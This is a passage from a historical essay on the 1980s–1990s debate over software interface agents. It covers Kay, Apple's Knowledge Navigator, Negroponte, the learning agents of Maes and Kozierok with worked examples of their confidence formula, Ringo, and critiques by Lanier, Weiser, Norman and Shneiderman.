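Hutchins and colleagues objected to the intermediary that most early interfaces put between users and their files, and their model world removed it. Alan Kay and Nicholas Negroponte wanted to keep the intermediary and make it competent. Through the 1980s, the case for doing so rested on essays, laboratory demonstrations and one famous film. Maes's programs of the early 1990s handled far fewer tasks than the agent in the film, but they were working software, and anyone could examine how they made a choice.

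### Kay's argument from numbers

Kay was an unlikely critic of direct manipulation. In the 1970s he had led the group at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto that built Smalltalk, a programming system with overlapping windows and a mouse. Both the Xerox Star and the Macintosh drew on that work.

In his 1984 *Scientific American* article "Computer Software", Alan Kay credited John McCarthy with the idea of an agent and Oliver Selfridge with the word, both at MIT in the 1950s. They imagined a program that would take a goal, work out the necessary operations and ask for advice in human terms when it got stuck.

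In a 1990 essay, "User Interface: A Personal View", Kay explained why people would need agents. He predicted that networks would soon hold far more than anyone could look through. A better search tool would not help enough, because people would still have to sit there and use it. They would need programs that took on their goals and searched in the background, and they would manage these programs instead of handling each object themselves. Maes and Kozierok took the term "indirect management" for this style from Kay's essay.

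The argument is strongest against Shneiderman's condition that the objects of interest stay visible, since no screen can display a trillion items. It is much weaker for a mailbox of fifty messages. It also doesn't explain how a program would come to share its owner's goals, which was the problem Maes took up.

### Apple's film

In October 1987 John Sculley, Apple's chief executive, ended a speech at Educom, a conference on computing in universities, with a film of about five minutes called *Knowledge Navigator*. In the film, a professor uses a tablet computer to prepare a lecture on deforestation in the Amazon, with help from a talking assistant in a bow tie who appears on the screen.

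| Scene | What the professor does | What the agent does unasked |
|---|---|---|
| He comes in | Opens the tablet | Lists his messages and the day's appointments |
| The lecture | Asks for his old notes, then for new articles he has not read | Checks whether he wants journal articles only; picks out one by a friend of his and summarises it |
| The friend | Tells the agent to contact her | Leaves a message when she is unavailable |
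| An old paper | Half remembers the author's name and what he argued | Nothing: it supplies the name, journal and date he was after |
| The data | Calls up the universities' research network, narrows it to Brazil and has 30 years of data copied | Nothing |
| The friend rings back | Takes the call and combines his simulation with hers | Interrupts to announce her |
| He leaves | Goes out | Answers the phone and takes a message from his mother |

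Five years later, the South China Morning Post's *Visionary ideas aid knowledge navigation* described the film as a morning's work done "without lifting a finger", which gives the agent too much credit. The professor chooses the sources, the place, the period and the comparison, while the agent mostly fetches things and deals with callers. The agent's most consequential choice is to single out one of the articles he has not read. He doesn't ask about the others, and his lecture follows from that one.

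The film's makers chose the talking agent for the audience's sake, not because they had a theory of interfaces. Without it, viewers would have watched a silent man pointing mysteriously at a screen, according to Dubberly Design Office (2007), the firm of the film's creative director, Hugh Dubberly. The makers had six weeks and about $60,000, and they expected viewers to recognise science fiction as soon as the computer spoke. In Dubberly Design Office's *How the Knowledge Navigator video came about*, Bud Colligan, who paid for the film out of Apple's marketing budget for higher education, recalls that Apple needed to show universities some vision of its future and that the film had nothing to do with the company's product strategy.

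Colligan also describes the drawing that started the project, which appeared in the last chapter of Sculley's memoir. It showed a screen with two joysticks, which the user would hold to "drive" through libraries of knowledge. That machine would have resembled the spatial systems Shneiderman praised in 1983, as well as his favourite example of direct manipulation, driving a car. The film kept the tablet but replaced the joysticks with a digital butler.

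Accounts of Kay's role differ. In the 2007 account, he gave advice during the research. According to Dubberly's *Making Knowledge Navigator* (2024), he joined only for later films, although his ideas were central to this one. While Apple was making the sequels, Kay said the main question was whether people wanted to use technology this way, rather than whether the technology was probable. In *Apple's Knowledge Navigator*, Newendorp, Sanaei and colleagues (2024) analysed the film's dialogue to find out why nobody had yet built such an agent. They found problems with privacy, trust and the business case as well as technical barriers. Fortune's *Intelligent assistant deja vu* (2011) counted the film among Apple's most embarrassing episodes.

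### Negroponte's butler

Negroponte, who founded the MIT Media Laboratory with Jerome Wiesner, had been writing since *The Architecture Machine* (1970) about machines that would get to know their users. His best-known version of the idea is in *Being Digital* (1995), which compares the ideal interface to a well-trained English butler. The butler answers the telephone, recognises the callers, knows when to disturb his employer and may tell a white lie on his behalf.

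In Negroponte's account, such a person is useful because they know both the subject and the person they are helping. A good cook knows about food and what the household likes. A film-loving sister-in-law who is asked what to see knows both the films and the person asking. A search program has only the subject knowledge, however good it becomes.

Negroponte thought people could delegate a task and still enjoy it, as people who employ a gardener can still garden when they feel like it. But he had no interest in logging in to a system or finding out someone's network address when he just wanted to get a message to a friend. In 1997 he made the case for delegation in "Agents: From Direct Manipulation to Delegation".

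The address example is persuasive because looking up an address is tedious and has only one right answer. The white lie would be harder to automate because it requires social judgment. A butler who tells a caller that his employer is out has judged the caller, the employer's mood and the likely consequences, drawing on a lifetime of dealing with people. A program would need that judgment as well as the employer's list of friends. Negroponte described the service well but said much less about how a program would acquire the knowledge to provide it.

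### What the Newton and Telescript delivered

Two products of the early 1990s promised something like an assistant. Apple released the Newton MessagePad, a handheld computer with a stylus, in August 1993. Users could write "lunch with Bob Tuesday" and tap a button marked "Assist". The software looked for words that matched its short list of actions, such as scheduling, calling or faxing, and filled in a form. Users still had to start each task, check the form and confirm it. The first model was notorious for misreading handwriting, so users spent some of the effort they saved on correcting words.

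General Magic, which former members of Apple's Macintosh team helped to found in 1990, gave the word "agent" another meaning. A program written in its language, Telescript, could stop on one computer, move across a network with its data and resume on another. An agent could go to an airline's computer, wait there for a fare to drop and then return to report the change. A permit limited how long an agent could exist and how much it could spend. AT&T opened a message service based on Telescript in 1994 and closed it two years later.

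A Telescript agent was independent in where and how long it ran, but a programmer had written in advance what it would do on arrival. Neither product learned what its owner would want done, so both were closer to automation than to agents, under the distinction drawn in section 1.

### Where the agent's knowledge comes from

Maes and Kozierok saw the same gap in the films that Apple, Hewlett-Packard, Digital and a Japanese project called FRIEND21 had made in 1990 and 1991. No available technique could produce the agents these films showed, because an agent needs a great deal of knowledge about its user and her software, which somebody has to supply.

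In Oval, users supplied the agent's knowledge by writing rules. Most researchers on intelligent interfaces had an expert supply this knowledge instead. UCEgo, for example, contained a large body of knowledge about Unix, which it used to infer what a user was trying to do, offer unrequested information and correct the user's misconceptions. Maes and Kozierok objected that an expert had to repeat most of this work for each new application. The knowledge was also fixed, so it could not adapt to each user's habits.

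Maes and Kozierok proposed that the agent should collect its knowledge by watching the user. Allen Cypher's Eager already did this over short periods. It noticed when someone was repeating a sequence of steps in Apple's HyperCard, offered to finish the sequence and then forgot it. Maes and Kozierok wanted to capture habits that lasted for weeks or months. *Agents that reduce work and information overload* (Maes, 1994), the article that made this research widely known, presented learning as an answer to the problems of competence, or how the agent gets its knowledge, and trust, or how a user becomes comfortable with handing work over.

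### One invitation, step by step

*A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings* (Kozierok and Maes, 1992) describes the method in most detail. Like the mail agent, the scheduling agent stores each situation with the action the user took. It describes a situation by 32 features that the programmers chose, covering the meeting, any conflicting meetings, and the user's day and week. The actions include accepting an invitation, asking for another time and declining.

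Suppose a professor's director invites her to a meeting at four o'clock on Friday. The agent measures how far this situation is from each one in its memory:

distance = sum over all features of (weight of the feature × difference between the two values)

The agent calculates both parts from her record. It treats two values as close if she has tended to act the same way on both, so Monday and Tuesday count as almost identical for someone who treats them alike. The weight depends on the value in the new invitation. If she decides on students' invitations case by case, "called by a student" counts for little, while "called by the director" may count heavily.

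With invented numbers, her five nearest cases might be these:

| Earlier invitation | Distance | What she did |
|---|---|---|
| Director, Thursday at four | 2 | Accepted |
| Director, Friday at three | 4 | Accepted |
| Student, Friday at four | 4 | Asked for another time |
| Director, Monday at ten | 5 | Accepted |
| Colleague, Thursday at two | 10 | Accepted |

Each case votes for its action with a strength of one divided by its distance. Accepting scores 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/10 = 1.05 and asking for another time scores 1/4 = 0.25, so the agent predicts that she will accept. It then calculates its confidence:

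confidence = [1 − (d₁/n₁) ÷ (d₂/n₂)] × (n₁ + n₂)/5

Here d₁ is the distance to the nearest case that supports the prediction, and n₁ is the number of supporting cases among the five. Likewise, d₂ and n₂ are the corresponding distance and count for cases that point to another action. Only cases closer than a fixed limit, which Kozierok and Maes set at 12, count towards n₁ and n₂. In the example, the confidence is [1 − (2/4) ÷ (4/1)] × 5/5, or about 0.88.

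If the professor has set her "tell-me" threshold at 0.3 and her "do-it" threshold at 0.8, the agent accepts the invitation and adds it to its report. Kozierok and Maes suggested that a user might also restrict the agent to meetings some time away, so that she could catch a mistake.

Earlier in the year, only the first three cases might have been within the limit, with the other two acceptances at distances of 15 and 20. Accepting is still the predicted action, but the confidence falls to [1 − (2/2) ÷ (4/1)] × 3/5 = 0.45, so the agent only suggests it. The factor of 3/5 lowers the confidence because only three of the five cases are within the limit.

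The resulting confidence is not a probability, because nothing in the formula guarantees that predictions with a confidence of 0.88 are right 88% of the time. If the student's invitation in the table were at a distance of 1, the vote would be nearly a tie, 1.05 against 1.00, but the confidence would still be 0.5, well above the threshold for a suggestion. Kozierok and Maes planned to show each user a graph of the agent's past predictions, right and wrong, at each level of confidence, so that she could see where to set her thresholds. The graph would have been at least as important as the formula, because without it she would not know how reliable predictions at a given confidence were.

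### Correction and bargaining

When a prediction is wrong, the agent shows the professor why it made that prediction and lets her say whether it rated the importance of the person calling the meeting, the other attendees or the topic too high or too low. If it predicted she would decline but she accepted because the university's president had called the meeting, she can give that reason, and the president's rating rises. The size of the change depends on how far apart the predicted and actual responses are on a scale from refusing outright to moving another appointment to make room.

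The ratings also serve when several people's agents look for a time to meet. The agent of the person calling the meeting collects the times when everyone is free, and each participant's agent scores those times from 0 to 100 by predicting how its user would respond. The initiating agent then calculates:

convenience of a time = sum over all participants of (that person's score for the time × the importance the others give that person)

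Suppose a director's importance adds up to 150 and two students' to 20 each. The director scores ten o'clock at 90 and three o'clock at 40, while both students score them at 10 and 100. Weighted by importance, the scores total 13,900 for ten o'clock and 10,000 for three o'clock, so everyone meets at ten. A secretary in a university department might well choose the same way, but would be unlikely to circulate each person's private estimate of how much their colleagues matter, as the agents do to make the calculation. Importance could also be negative, and a person with a negative total would push the meeting away from the times she liked best.

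### The published tests

Kozierok and Maes tested the scheduling agents on invented data so they could simulate several months of meetings quickly. They imagined a professor, her director and six students, based mostly on real people, and gave each a timetable and preferences. They then wrote a series of meeting requests and decided how each person would respond. They fed the requests and responses to the agents and recorded the agents' predictions.

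They published graphs for seven agents but gave no overall accuracy rate. They left out each agent's first five predictions because these were essentially random. After that, wrong predictions became much rarer, confidence in the right ones began to rise and confidence in the wrong ones stayed low. Learning was easier for one agent because its user disliked standing weekly meetings. She received many similar invitations one by one, and each gave the agent another example.

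The agents twice had to find a time for the whole group within a given week, and both times they found one everyone could accept. The second was less convenient for two people, but a check by hand found no time that would have suited everybody better.

These results show that the method can recover a pattern when there is one. Kozierok and Maes created the pattern by giving each imaginary person fixed preferences and choosing responses to match. The two researchers expected agents to take longer with real people, who are less consistent. The argument about trust also depends on whether people would read the reports, set sensible thresholds and feel comfortable with the arrangement, which tests with imaginary users could not show.

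Similar work at Carnegie Mellon University had also given promising results. A calendar assistant there used a decision tree and a neural network to find general patterns in past cases and predict the place, length and day of a meeting. Maes and Kozierok preferred to keep the individual cases, partly because generalizing loses details.

By 1995 the mail agent was called Maxims and worked with Eudora, a popular mail program. MIT News reported that it displayed its recommended actions in an extra column, so users could see them alongside their usual list of messages. That year Maes told *Wired*, in an interview archived by Elon University, that she expected Maxims to become a product within about two years.

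### Why learning slowly was supposed to create trust

Shneiderman raised his objection to agents at a conference panel in 1991, before the 1997 debates. He argued that a sophisticated, autonomous agent would leave its user feeling that she had lost control and no longer understood what was happening. Maes and Kozierok found this convincing, but only for an agent that has all its abilities from the start.

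Their agent starts out knowing almost nothing, so the user does nearly all the work. It then begins to offer suggestions, each with a confidence value and, if she asks, the past cases behind it. By comparing the suggestions with what she would have done, she learns how the agent chooses and where it goes wrong. She can delegate some kinds of decisions and keep others, or delegate none. By the time the agent acts alone, she has watched it for weeks, much as a manager watches a new assistant. The argument for delegating gradually is a good one for any decision that comes up often.

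Trust earned on routine decisions is a weaker guide to rare ones. Suppose an agent has correctly accepted forty departmental meetings, earning some trust, and the forty-first invitation, from the same director at the usual hour, is to a disciplinary hearing. If none of the 32 features captures the difference, the agent will find very close matches and assign high confidence to its prediction. The user's experience won't protect her either, because months of correct predictions have taught her to trust the agent on such invitations. The agent also chooses only among actions taken in the five nearest cases, so it cannot suggest a new one, such as calling a lawyer.

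A user's trust can also distort the evidence an agent learns from. The agent treats a suggestion she accepts like a decision she made herself. If she starts approving suggestions without reading them, the agent records those approvals as preferences, which give it more support for the same suggestion in the next similar case. Even careful observation can mislead, because people do many things they don't like. Maes made this point about news in an interview reprinted in *Intelligence Augmentation* (Writings by Ray Kurzweil). A program can infer a reader's interests from what she reads, but it may have to ask her, since she can finish an article and wish she hadn't read it.

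When a user's habits change, the agent still relies on old examples. If a lecturer's free afternoon moves from Tuesday to Thursday in the new term, the agent will keep trying to leave her Tuesday afternoons free for a while. The agent deleted its oldest examples when its memory was full, and Kozierok and Maes considered letting them fade gradually instead. They also wanted users to be able to tell the agent that some recent behaviour would no longer be a good guide. According to University of Waterloo lecture slides on the work of Maes's group, its agents eventually let a user browse what they had recorded and tell them to forget.

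But forgetting makes rare cases harder to handle. With fifty messages a day, a memory of 5,000 examples would cover only a hundred days, so the agent would have lost last year's message from the tax office before this year's arrived. A larger memory would keep the tax message, but it would also keep outdated habits. The user could train the agent with a made-up example or state a firm rule, but then she would have to notice the need and describe it herself, which learning was meant to spare her.

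The slow start follows from the argument for trust. An agent that begins with no knowledge is useless at first, so its user has to do everything herself. Maes's group tried to shorten this period by letting agents consult one another. A new agent with no relevant cases could post a question on a bulletin board, ask other people's agents what they would do, and learn over time which agents to rely on. This makes the agent useful sooner, but its early suggestions reflect other people's habits, and the user has had less time to see how it arrives at its suggestions.

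### Ringo and Firefly

Ringo, which Upendra Shardanand and Maes opened to the public in 1994, relied on other people from the beginning. It recommended music by a method now known as collaborative filtering, which predicts one person's taste from the ratings of people with similar taste and needs no description of the music. Users rated artists from 1 to 7, with 4 as the neutral point. In *Social Information Filtering* (1995), Shardanand and Maes compared several ways of measuring how alike two users are, and the best overall used the artists that both had rated:

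similarity of x and y = Σ(xᵢ − 4)(yᵢ − 4) ÷ √[Σ(xᵢ − 4)² × Σ(yᵢ − 4)²]

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the two users' ratings of artist i. The result is close to 1 if they like and dislike the same artists and negative if they disagree. To predict a rating, Ringo averaged the ratings of users above a chosen level of similarity, giving more weight to the more similar ones. If a user with a similarity of 0.9 gave an artist 7 and another with 0.7 gave 5, the prediction would be (0.9 × 7 + 0.7 × 5) ÷ 1.6, or about 6.1. Firefly, which Maes co-founded in 1995, turned this kind of filtering into a commercial service for music and films. The method could suggest an artist the user had never heard of, which an agent that only copied her own past actions could not do. It still needed enough ratings from her to find similar users, and it could not predict a rating for an artist nobody had rated. The mail agent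 could support a suggestion by showing her messages she had filed herself, but Ringo's recommendations were harder for her to check because most of the evidence came from strangers.

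## 1992 to 1996: The charge that agents diminish their users

Maes's group treated the faults of agents as problems that better methods could solve. Jaron Lanier, a composer who had founded VPL, one of the first virtual-reality companies, thought the whole idea was a mistake. In *Agents of Alienation*, printed in *interactions* in July 1995, he called intelligent agents "both wrong and evil". He argued that they were evil because people make less of themselves to suit the program, and wrong because they confuse the feedback that leads to good design.

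### Advertisers, bottlenecks and cartoons

Lanier began with practical objections, though he said they were not what angered him. If people saw the world through agents, advertisers would try to control the agents by bribery or hacking. Agents would also resemble one another more than people do, so they would narrow what reached the public, much as broadcasting had. An agent's picture of its user's interests would be a cartoon that reinforced itself. It might treat an interest in Balinese ritual as an interest in travel and recommend a travel game show.

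In *My Problem with Agents*, a later essay for *Wired*, Lanier developed the point about advertisers. He predicted that advertising agencies would become "counter-agent agencies". They might not need to hack anything, because they could learn how agents choose and then design offers to attract them. Ordinary people without that knowledge would become invisible. He worried most about agents that might one day shop for medicine or a child's education.

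Lanier accepted that believers could answer any specific objection by imagining a better agent. He probably conceded too much on advertisers, because the better agents became, the more people would rely on them and the more a seller would gain by influencing them. Whether the cartoon objection holds depends more on how the agent works. Ringo used only people's ratings and had no categories such as "travel", so it could not have made the Balinese mistake, but it could still confine a listener to the tastes of people like her.

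### The five steps

Lanier's main argument starts from the claim that an agent differs from an ordinary filter only in the mind of its user. She changes herself to make the program look smart, and he described how:

1. She defers to the program because it is supposed to be smart and autonomous.
2. She begins to think of the computer as being like a person, as a child does with a teddy bear.
3. By "unavoidable psychological algebra", she begins to think of herself as being like the computer.
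4. A computer, unlike a teddy bear, consists of ideas. She limits herself to the categories and procedures it contains, without realising what she has lost.
5. An agent makes this much worse because it contains a model of her. She unconsciously keeps to behaviour that fits the model.

Lanier's example of lost possibilities was music becoming MIDI, a standard that lets computers and electronic instruments exchange music as notes and other coded events. He explained the worry in Edge's *The Prodigy* (1996). Someone who plays an acoustic instrument can keep discovering things in its sound for decades, and "notes" are only an interpretation of that sound. In music software the notes are real, because a programmer has to build the program out of ideas. Musicians who only rearranged those ideas would produce something bland. Lanier thought that ordinary software diminishes a person's creative work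 in this way, and that an agent diminishes the person.

### Which steps could anyone check?

The claim about deference is the easiest to test. Researchers could give two groups the same mail filter, call it an "agent" for one group and a "filter" for the other, and count the misfiled messages that each group overlooks. Lanier reported no such experiment. He told readers to watch how people using Apple's Newton favoured tasks that fitted its database, such as "Call Mom!". But the Newton did not learn its owner's preferences, so the example is weak evidence of how software that models its users affects them. It shows people adapting to a program's categories, which ordinary software also has.

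The weakest part of the argument is the move from "the computer is like a person" to "I am like a computer". Sack's *Artificial Human Nature*, a 1997 critique for the journal *Design Issues*, cites contrary evidence from the sociologist Sherry Turkle, who had studied how people reacted to ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist. She found that using it strengthened their sense that people were not like computers at all. A conversation with ELIZA is very different from years of using an agent, but if Turkle was right, the "algebra" that leads from the first belief to the second is at least avoidable.

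Lanier's conclusion may not depend on people believing that computers are intelligent. In his *Wired* essay he noted that many people already arrange their lives to look good in the crude databases behind credit ratings. They don't have to think a database is clever to do this, since lenders reward them for it. Someone might likewise stick to the kinds of film her agent recommends best, fitting herself to its model for practical reasons.

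Lanier also drew on the Turing test. The usual argument is that a judge who cannot tell a machine from a person by what they type has no scientific basis for giving them a different status. Lanier replied that the judge might fail because the machine had become smarter or because the human had become stupider, and that the test cannot distinguish the two. An agent that seems to know its user raises the same doubt, but researchers could investigate it by stopping a mail agent from learning while it continued to make predictions. If the predictions improved over a year, either the user or her mail must have become more regular. A comparison with people who filed by hand would help to show which.

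No experiment could settle whether people are diminished when their habits become more regular. Lanier held that science cannot measure experience, that people are always a step ahead of the best theories about them, and that software models therefore cannot represent them. He acknowledged that science would leave the matter uncertain, so people had to choose a "fantasy" to act on, and he preferred the humanist one to the materialist one. Someone who chose the materialist one could agree that her listening habits had become more regular and see no harm in it.

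Lanier feared that people would limit themselves to fit a bad model of them, but the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff worried more about a good model. *Will Software Agents Rob Us Of Our Identities* (Rushkoff, 1998) described a program that learned a person's taste in films until it could predict what she would like better than she could. Rushkoff compared this to the belief that a photograph steals the soul. The comparison is weak, because a program can copy someone's taste without taking it away from her. His stronger point was that a person who sends an agent is one or more steps removed from the effects of her own actions.

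### Is an agent still an agent if its user can edit it?

A defender of agents could offer to show the user her profile and let her change it. Lanier said this would satisfy him, but that doing so would have "murdered the agent by exposing its murky guts to sunlight". He defined an agent as a way of using a program in which the user has given up her autonomy, so in his view a program with the same capabilities would not be an agent if its user took responsibility for understanding and editing what it did.

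Lanier's definition makes part of his thesis true automatically, because he would not call a program an agent if it left its user's autonomy intact. Other parts can be tested, such as whether products sold as agents lead people to stop checking them, and whether those people's interests then narrow. But the definition also limits what his criticism covers. Maes's mail agent could show the messages behind each suggestion, and it let the user set the thresholds. Maes considered it an agent throughout, but by Lanier's definition it would have stopped being one once its user understood it and took charge.

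Lanier also conflated working unattended with being hidden from view. A mail rule works unattended, but its owner can still read and correct it. A learning program is harder to follow because each new example may change its choices, so its user would have to keep checking it. That supports a more modest version of his argument, which he gave in *Wired*, that an agent can seem autonomous only if its user chooses not to look inside. An agent saves the most time for users who don't look, so they may never open even a good editing screen.

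### What designers fail to hear

Lanier's charge that agents confuse feedback does not depend on any view of what a person is. He argued that people can tell whether a tool is good but make allowances for an agent. Novices already blame themselves when a computer is hard to use, and a programmer who can describe a program's odd behaviour as autonomy has less reason to improve the interface. Lanier's model of good work was the Macintosh, which he thought did only what other computers could do but made it clear.

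Lanier's claim is plausible, but users did not excuse the Newton's notorious mistakes in reading handwriting. The claim applies better to errors that users never notice, such as when an agent leaves out a good article.

In the 1995 *Wired* interview archived by Elon University, Maes called agents "the only solution" to the complexity of the online world and doubted that better interfaces would be enough. Lanier proposed that people instead write their own queries in a search engine such as AltaVista. Users then choose the question, but the engine still ranks the results by a method that few of them understand.

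### The replies from MIT

Maes and Lanier debated agents on the "brain tennis" pages of HotWired, *Wired*'s website. In a January 1998 interview with Edge, Maes offered to answer his objections in advance. She said she used the word "agent" to remind people that they were delegating, and that an agent, like an estate agent, might not do the job as they would have done it. She therefore expected the word to make people cautious, whereas Lanier expected it to make them defer to the software. The experiment with two names for one mail filter would test both claims.

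Adapting a line from the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, she said that every extension of ourselves is also an amputation. Her example was that people who used pocket calculators had lost their tricks for mental arithmetic. She was happy to stop keeping track of the milk in her fridge, but said that a news agent that kept choosing similar articles could give its user tunnel vision.

Maes's group had built a personalised newspaper in two versions. One selected articles for the reader, and the other kept the whole newspaper and highlighted the articles the agent expected to interest the reader. She favoured highlighting because the reader could still come across something unexpected. Highlighting answers the cartoon objection well for a newspaper, because editors have already cut the day's events down to a readable size. It works less well for the web, where Kay's case for agents was strongest,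 because nobody can look through the whole web for highlights.

In an online forum run by the Ars Electronica festival, Maes also rejected the idea that an agent simulates its user. She wrote that an agent automates only the more predictable parts of the user's behaviour, and that people are more creative than that. This answers the complaint that software cannot represent a person, but leaves open whether using an agent makes more of the user's behaviour predictable.

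John Brockman, interviewing Maes for Edge, suggested that companies would control most agents and exploit what they learned about people. Maes replied that the information should belong to the user. Firefly and Netscape had proposed a standard, which Microsoft later supported, for storing a user's profile in the browser and letting her decide what each site could see. The standard would have limited what sellers knew about her, but it would not have stopped Lanier's counter-agent agencies, which needed to know how her agent made its choices.

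According to Lanier, Negroponte responded that it was "irresponsible" to present the argument in public "because it could mislead people". This is an objection to publishing the argument and gives no reason to think it false. Lanier also reported that both Negroponte and Maes saw agents as a social equaliser that could give poorer people the kind of staff only the rich had been able to afford. Lanier answered that truly disadvantaged people needed food and shelter.

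Sack, who worked at the MIT Media Laboratory, pointed out that Negroponte had also called humanism the goal of his work with machines. He accused Lanier of treating human nature as fixed. That seems unfair, since Lanier's five steps describe technology changing people. But Sack also argued that people's needs and wants differ, partly because of the technologies they have lived with. If so, Lanier could not assume that everyone would regard the same changes as losses.

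### Weiser's invisible computer

Mark Weiser, who headed the computer science laboratory at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, had attacked agents three years before Lanier's essay. Weiser (1992), in *Does Ubiquitous Computing Need Interface Agents?*, argued that people do best when absorbed in what they are doing, and that the best tools escape notice, as a pencil does while someone is writing. An assistant, in his view, keeps the computer in the foreground. An agent helping a pilot avoid a collision would act like a co-pilot and call out "go right and down". Weiser wanted the cockpit to give the pilot a continuous background sense of the surrounding airspace, so that the pilot would no more fly into another aircraft than walk into a wall.

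He also made his case against Negroponte on stage at the Media Laboratory, in front of 700 people. Weiser (1996), in *Open House*, recalled that an actor dressed as a butler introduced the speakers and made snide remarks. Weiser found the butler fun up to a point, but distracting and intrusive. OSnews' *computers should not act like human beings* quotes another of his objections, that even two people need a lot of time and attention to work smoothly as a team. An agent modelled on a human assistant might therefore require some of the effort it was supposed to save its user.

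Weiser's 1992 talk also attacked the belief that people know what they want. He said they muddle through and never do exactly the same thing twice. If so, an agent that needed exact repetition would not work, but Maes's agents needed only similar cases. Weiser conceded that an agent was the better model for filtering information and controlling access to a person, tasks that covered much of what Maes's group was building.

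Weiser's own proposal was a computer that anticipated people's needs, required no commands and went unnoticed. It would hardly have reassured Lanier, since people don't think to inspect or correct a computer they don't notice.

### Norman on control and expectations

Norman had warned in 1986 that users of intelligent tools could become bystanders. In *How Might People Interact with Agents* (Norman, 1994), he argued that the main difficulties with agents would be social. People had to feel in control, and the record of automation gave them little reason for confidence. Norman would not fly in a plane without pilots. He wanted users to be able to find out what an agent had done, trace its steps and undo any they disliked. He also wanted the agent to ask before doing anything expensive. At first people might want to hear about every action. Later, full reports would annoy them, but they would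 still want to be able to request one, just as people like to be able to check their bank records.

Users can feel in control when they are not, so Norman also asked for technical safeguards to keep everything actually under control. Without them, a reassuring report would encourage the deference that Lanier described. Norman admitted that nobody yet knew how to provide all this. Still, he thought that designers could eliminate or reduce each of the dangers, whereas Lanier objected to treating any program as an agent. Few people would say that drivers became lesser beings when they no longer had to adjust the choke and the spark advance, two engine controls, by hand. Norman noted that most drivers were delighted to forget about them.

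Norman was equally concerned that people would expect too much of agents. When a program recognises spoken words, people tend to assume that it understands language. If it seems to have goals of its own, they expect it to understand theirs. A human face with suitable expressions would raise expectations further. Norman saw no moral problem in this as long as nobody was deceiving the user, but he advised designers to let people who disliked human-like agents do without them.

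## 1990 to 2007: Faces, characters and the dispute over human-like agents

Norman worried that a human face would make people expect too much of a program. Brenda Laurel, a designer trained in theatre, argued in "Interface Agents: Metaphors with Character" that a well-chosen character could give them accurate expectations. Her chapter appeared in the same 1990 book as Kay's essay on agents.

### The case for characters

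People readily guess from a few visible traits how someone will behave, so Laurel wanted designers to give each character traits that suited its job. If a program looks like a dog, for example, a user may expect it to fetch the electronic newspaper but not to have opinions about the news. According to *Computer as theatre*, a summary of her later book, Laurel wanted agents modelled on dramatic characters rather than on complete human personalities. A dramatic character is simpler than a real person, so its actions are easier to predict.

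Shneiderman complained that agents are unpredictable, whereas Laurel expected a character to make a program more predictable. That works only if the program behaves consistently with the character, and Laurel recognised the danger that people would expect human understanding from a human figure.

In *Designing Agents as if People Mattered*, Erickson, who worked at Apple, gave a different reason for showing agents on the screen. The files and folders in a graphical interface are passive. A user who meets an unfamiliar object knows that she can move it or open it, and that it will stay where she puts it. If some folders began to grab documents on their own, she could no longer count on any folder to behave this way. Erickson therefore preferred to keep objects passive and let only visible agents act on their own. Users would then need a clear sign of which things can act, but the sign need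 not be a face. He pointed out that a scheduling agent could appear as a public calendar that offered only the times its rules allowed.

In Apple's Guides project, high-school students explored an encyclopedia of early American history with the help of stock characters such as a settler woman, a preacher and an inventor. Each character was a simple icon that suggested articles related to its own interests, so the inventor might suggest an article on mining machinery to a student reading about the gold rush.

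The students read identities and feelings into these icons. If the inventor's first suggestion was a biography of Samuel Morse, they often assumed that the inventor was Morse. One student became angry when the preacher led her to an article on Illinois for no reason she could see, and did not want to continue with him. When a software fault made a guide vanish, another student decided that the guide "got mad" and wondered whether taking its next suggestion would bring it back. Erickson found it hard to believe that anyone would have thought this about a vanished window. These are only anecdotes, but they suggest a limit to Laurel's method, which is that designers who choose a character's traits can't stop users from inventing more.

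### Social rules without a face

Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University found that people applied social rules to computers even without a character. In the talk *Computers Are Social Actors*, Nass (1992) described experiments in which experienced computer users followed the rule that praise from others is more valid than self-praise.

Nass, Steuer and Tauber published this work in 1994. In one experiment, which Erickson describes in simplified form, people took a lesson on a computer, then a test, and then heard an evaluation that praised the lesson. Some people used one computer for all three, while others got the test and the praise from a second computer. The only human-like feature was a voice. People rated the lesson much more favourably when the praise came from the second computer.

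Nass and colleagues also tested whether people are polite to computers. In a study published in 1999, 30 people worked with a text-based computer and then evaluated its performance on the same computer, on an identical one or on paper. Those who answered on the same computer gave higher and more uniform ratings, as people do when the person asking for their opinion is the one being evaluated. A second study of 30 people found the same result with computers that spoke. Participants in this research firmly denied being polite to a machine.

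In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) concluded from a long series of such experiments that people respond to computers and televisions much as they respond to other people. The experiments on praise and politeness do not show that software should have a face, because they compared different sources of praise or ways of asking questions, rather than software with and without a face. Text alone was enough to produce politeness, so a designer who wants social responses may not need to add anything.

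The experiments also measured what people said about a computer, not how well they worked with it. The politeness result is a reason to distrust some favourable ratings. If people are more polite to a program with a face, they could rate it higher without it being more useful.

Erickson objected to calling these responses social interaction. In a conversation, each person notices what the other means and adjusts. Computers in the 1990s could not do this, so people's readiness to treat them socially gave designers an extra problem.

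Brennan's group had tested human-like language on an airline reservation system. The system opened with "Enter first request", "Please enter your first request" or "How may I help you?" People were equally successful with all three and considered none more intelligent than the others. But those who got the most human greeting used more indirect and polite phrases, which could cause problems in a system that understood only short, plain requests.

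### Shneiderman's objections

Shneiderman's five objections to human-like interfaces, listed in section 1, need separate examination because they rest on different kinds of evidence.

**They mislead designers.** In his 1997 paper on comprehensible and predictable interfaces, Shneiderman argued that designers wrongly took conversation between people as a model for using computers. He listed human-like bank terminals, talking cars, teaching programs and postal machines as failures. He gave no details in the list of why each one failed, and the results may vary by country. In 1996 Tomoko Koda, a student of Maes, described Japanese cash machines on which a cartoon woman bowed and smiled while customers waited. Koda felt comfortable with her, but thought that Americans, who had used faceless machines for decades, would not expect a face.

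**Adaptive systems make users anxious.** When one makes a surprising change, users have to stop and work out what happened. They may then worry about the next change and about how to restore the previous state. A program could ask permission first, but Shneiderman thought the question itself might annoy users and break their concentration.

**They interfere with prediction.** Erickson's account of DowQuest, a news search service with a plain text interface, supports this objection but suggests that a face is not the cause. Users could type a question in ordinary English, so many assumed that DowQuest understood it, but it only counted words. Some gave up for good after the first list of articles contained obvious mistakes. Others asked for more articles like one they had chosen and found the same article at the top of the new list, because it was the closest match to itself. They concluded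 that there was nothing else to find and stopped reading.

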